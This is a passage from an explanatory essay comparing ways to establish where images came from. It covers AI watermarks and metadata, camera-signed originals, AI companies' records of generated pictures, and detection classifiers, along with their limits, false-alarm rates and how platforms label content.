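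In the same experiments, labeling emotional posts "AI-enhanced" reduced engagement by about 24 points, roughly half the drop for "AI-generated". Honest users would therefore lose less engagement if labels showed how much AI had contributed. C2PA metadata can record that, but a SynthID detection alone can't show it. A hidden watermark also does an honest user no harm until somebody checks for it and shows the result, so the harm comes mostly from how platforms and accusers use marks.

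Masnick also argues that deepfakes have not been much of a problem, because people have rightly called out most AI-altered content. That is hard to establish, since no one can count the fakes that went unnoticed. The Sora protest videos convinced many people even with their logos on. His warning that people dismiss real footage as fake is stronger, and watermarks can make that problem worse.

### Other ways to establish where a picture came from

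None of the alternatives works for every kind of picture.

| Method | Fake that people repost carelessly | Determined deceiver's fake | Real photograph that somebody calls fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI watermark or metadata | Often helps | Rarely helps | Can do harm |
| Signed camera original | Little help | Little help | Helps if the camera signed it |
| Generator's own records | Helps if the company searches them | Helps only if that company's generator made it | Little help |
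| Classifier | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps | Can help or do harm |

Signing real photographs reverses the incentive to remove marks. A deceiver benefits from removing an AI mark, but a photographer wants to keep her camera's signature so she can show it to anyone who calls the picture fake. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) argues for marking authentic content on the device that captures it, partly because AI watermarks are easy to bypass and people can fake them. Google's Pixel 10 already signs every photo as it takes it, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026). Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a YouTube notice that reads "Captured with a camera".

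EFF, a digital rights group, points out that most cameras will never sign their photographs, so a missing signature can't prove that a photograph is fake. Most images online will have neither an AI watermark nor a camera signature. A signature also doesn't guarantee that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. Platforms often strip the signature from uploads, so the photographer may have to show people the original file.

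An AI company can also keep copies of the pictures its generator makes and compare a suspicious picture with them. A picture that has lost its watermark could still match the company's copy, because regeneration is meant to preserve what the picture shows. Brookings, a research institute, lists such searchable records alongside watermarks and classifiers as ways to detect AI content. OpenAI's internal search tools for Sora videos are one example.

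The records cover only one company's output and contain nothing from open-weight models that people run at home. The public can't search OpenAI's records, so a fact-checker has to ask the company. Somebody also has to maintain the records after a product closes, as Sora has. Keeping a copy or fingerprint of everything users make also creates a privacy risk, since a leak or court order could reveal private pictures or who made them.

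Classifiers are programs trained to recognise AI images from traces in the picture. They need no cooperation from whoever made the image, so they are one of the few options for unmarked output from open-weight models. But they can be unreliable. According to Poynter, The New York Times found AI detection tools of little help when journalists had to decide whether a photo President Trump had posted of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs was real. Transformer reports that WITNESS found such tools struggle with unfamiliar formats and with languages that are rare in their training data.

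Even a fairly good classifier would wrongly flag many real photographs. Suppose one catches 90% of AI images and flags 5% of real ones. Of the 1,000 images in the earlier example, it would catch 270 of the 300 AI images but also flag 35 of the 700 real photographs. A detector for a hidden watermark, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, would flag almost none of those photographs, but it would miss every AI image that had lost its watermark or never had one.

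Platforms can combine all these signals when somebody uploads a picture, before others share it. Tobac wants AI companies and social networks to work together on this, with detection at both and large teams of moderators. Platforms also have evidence outside the picture that a watermark remover can't erase, such as whether a new account posts hundreds of clips a day. Audits suggest that platforms still miss many labels they could easily read, so they could improve without new technology.

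Platforms could also make labels harder to overlook. Sørensen reports that YouTube announced more prominent AI labels in May 2026, directly below ordinary videos and on top of short ones. The full-screen warning in the Canadian study went further and kept some people from seeing the posts. A warning that strong makes mistakes more harmful, because someone who added a false AI mark to a real photograph of the flood could use the platform's warning to hide it.
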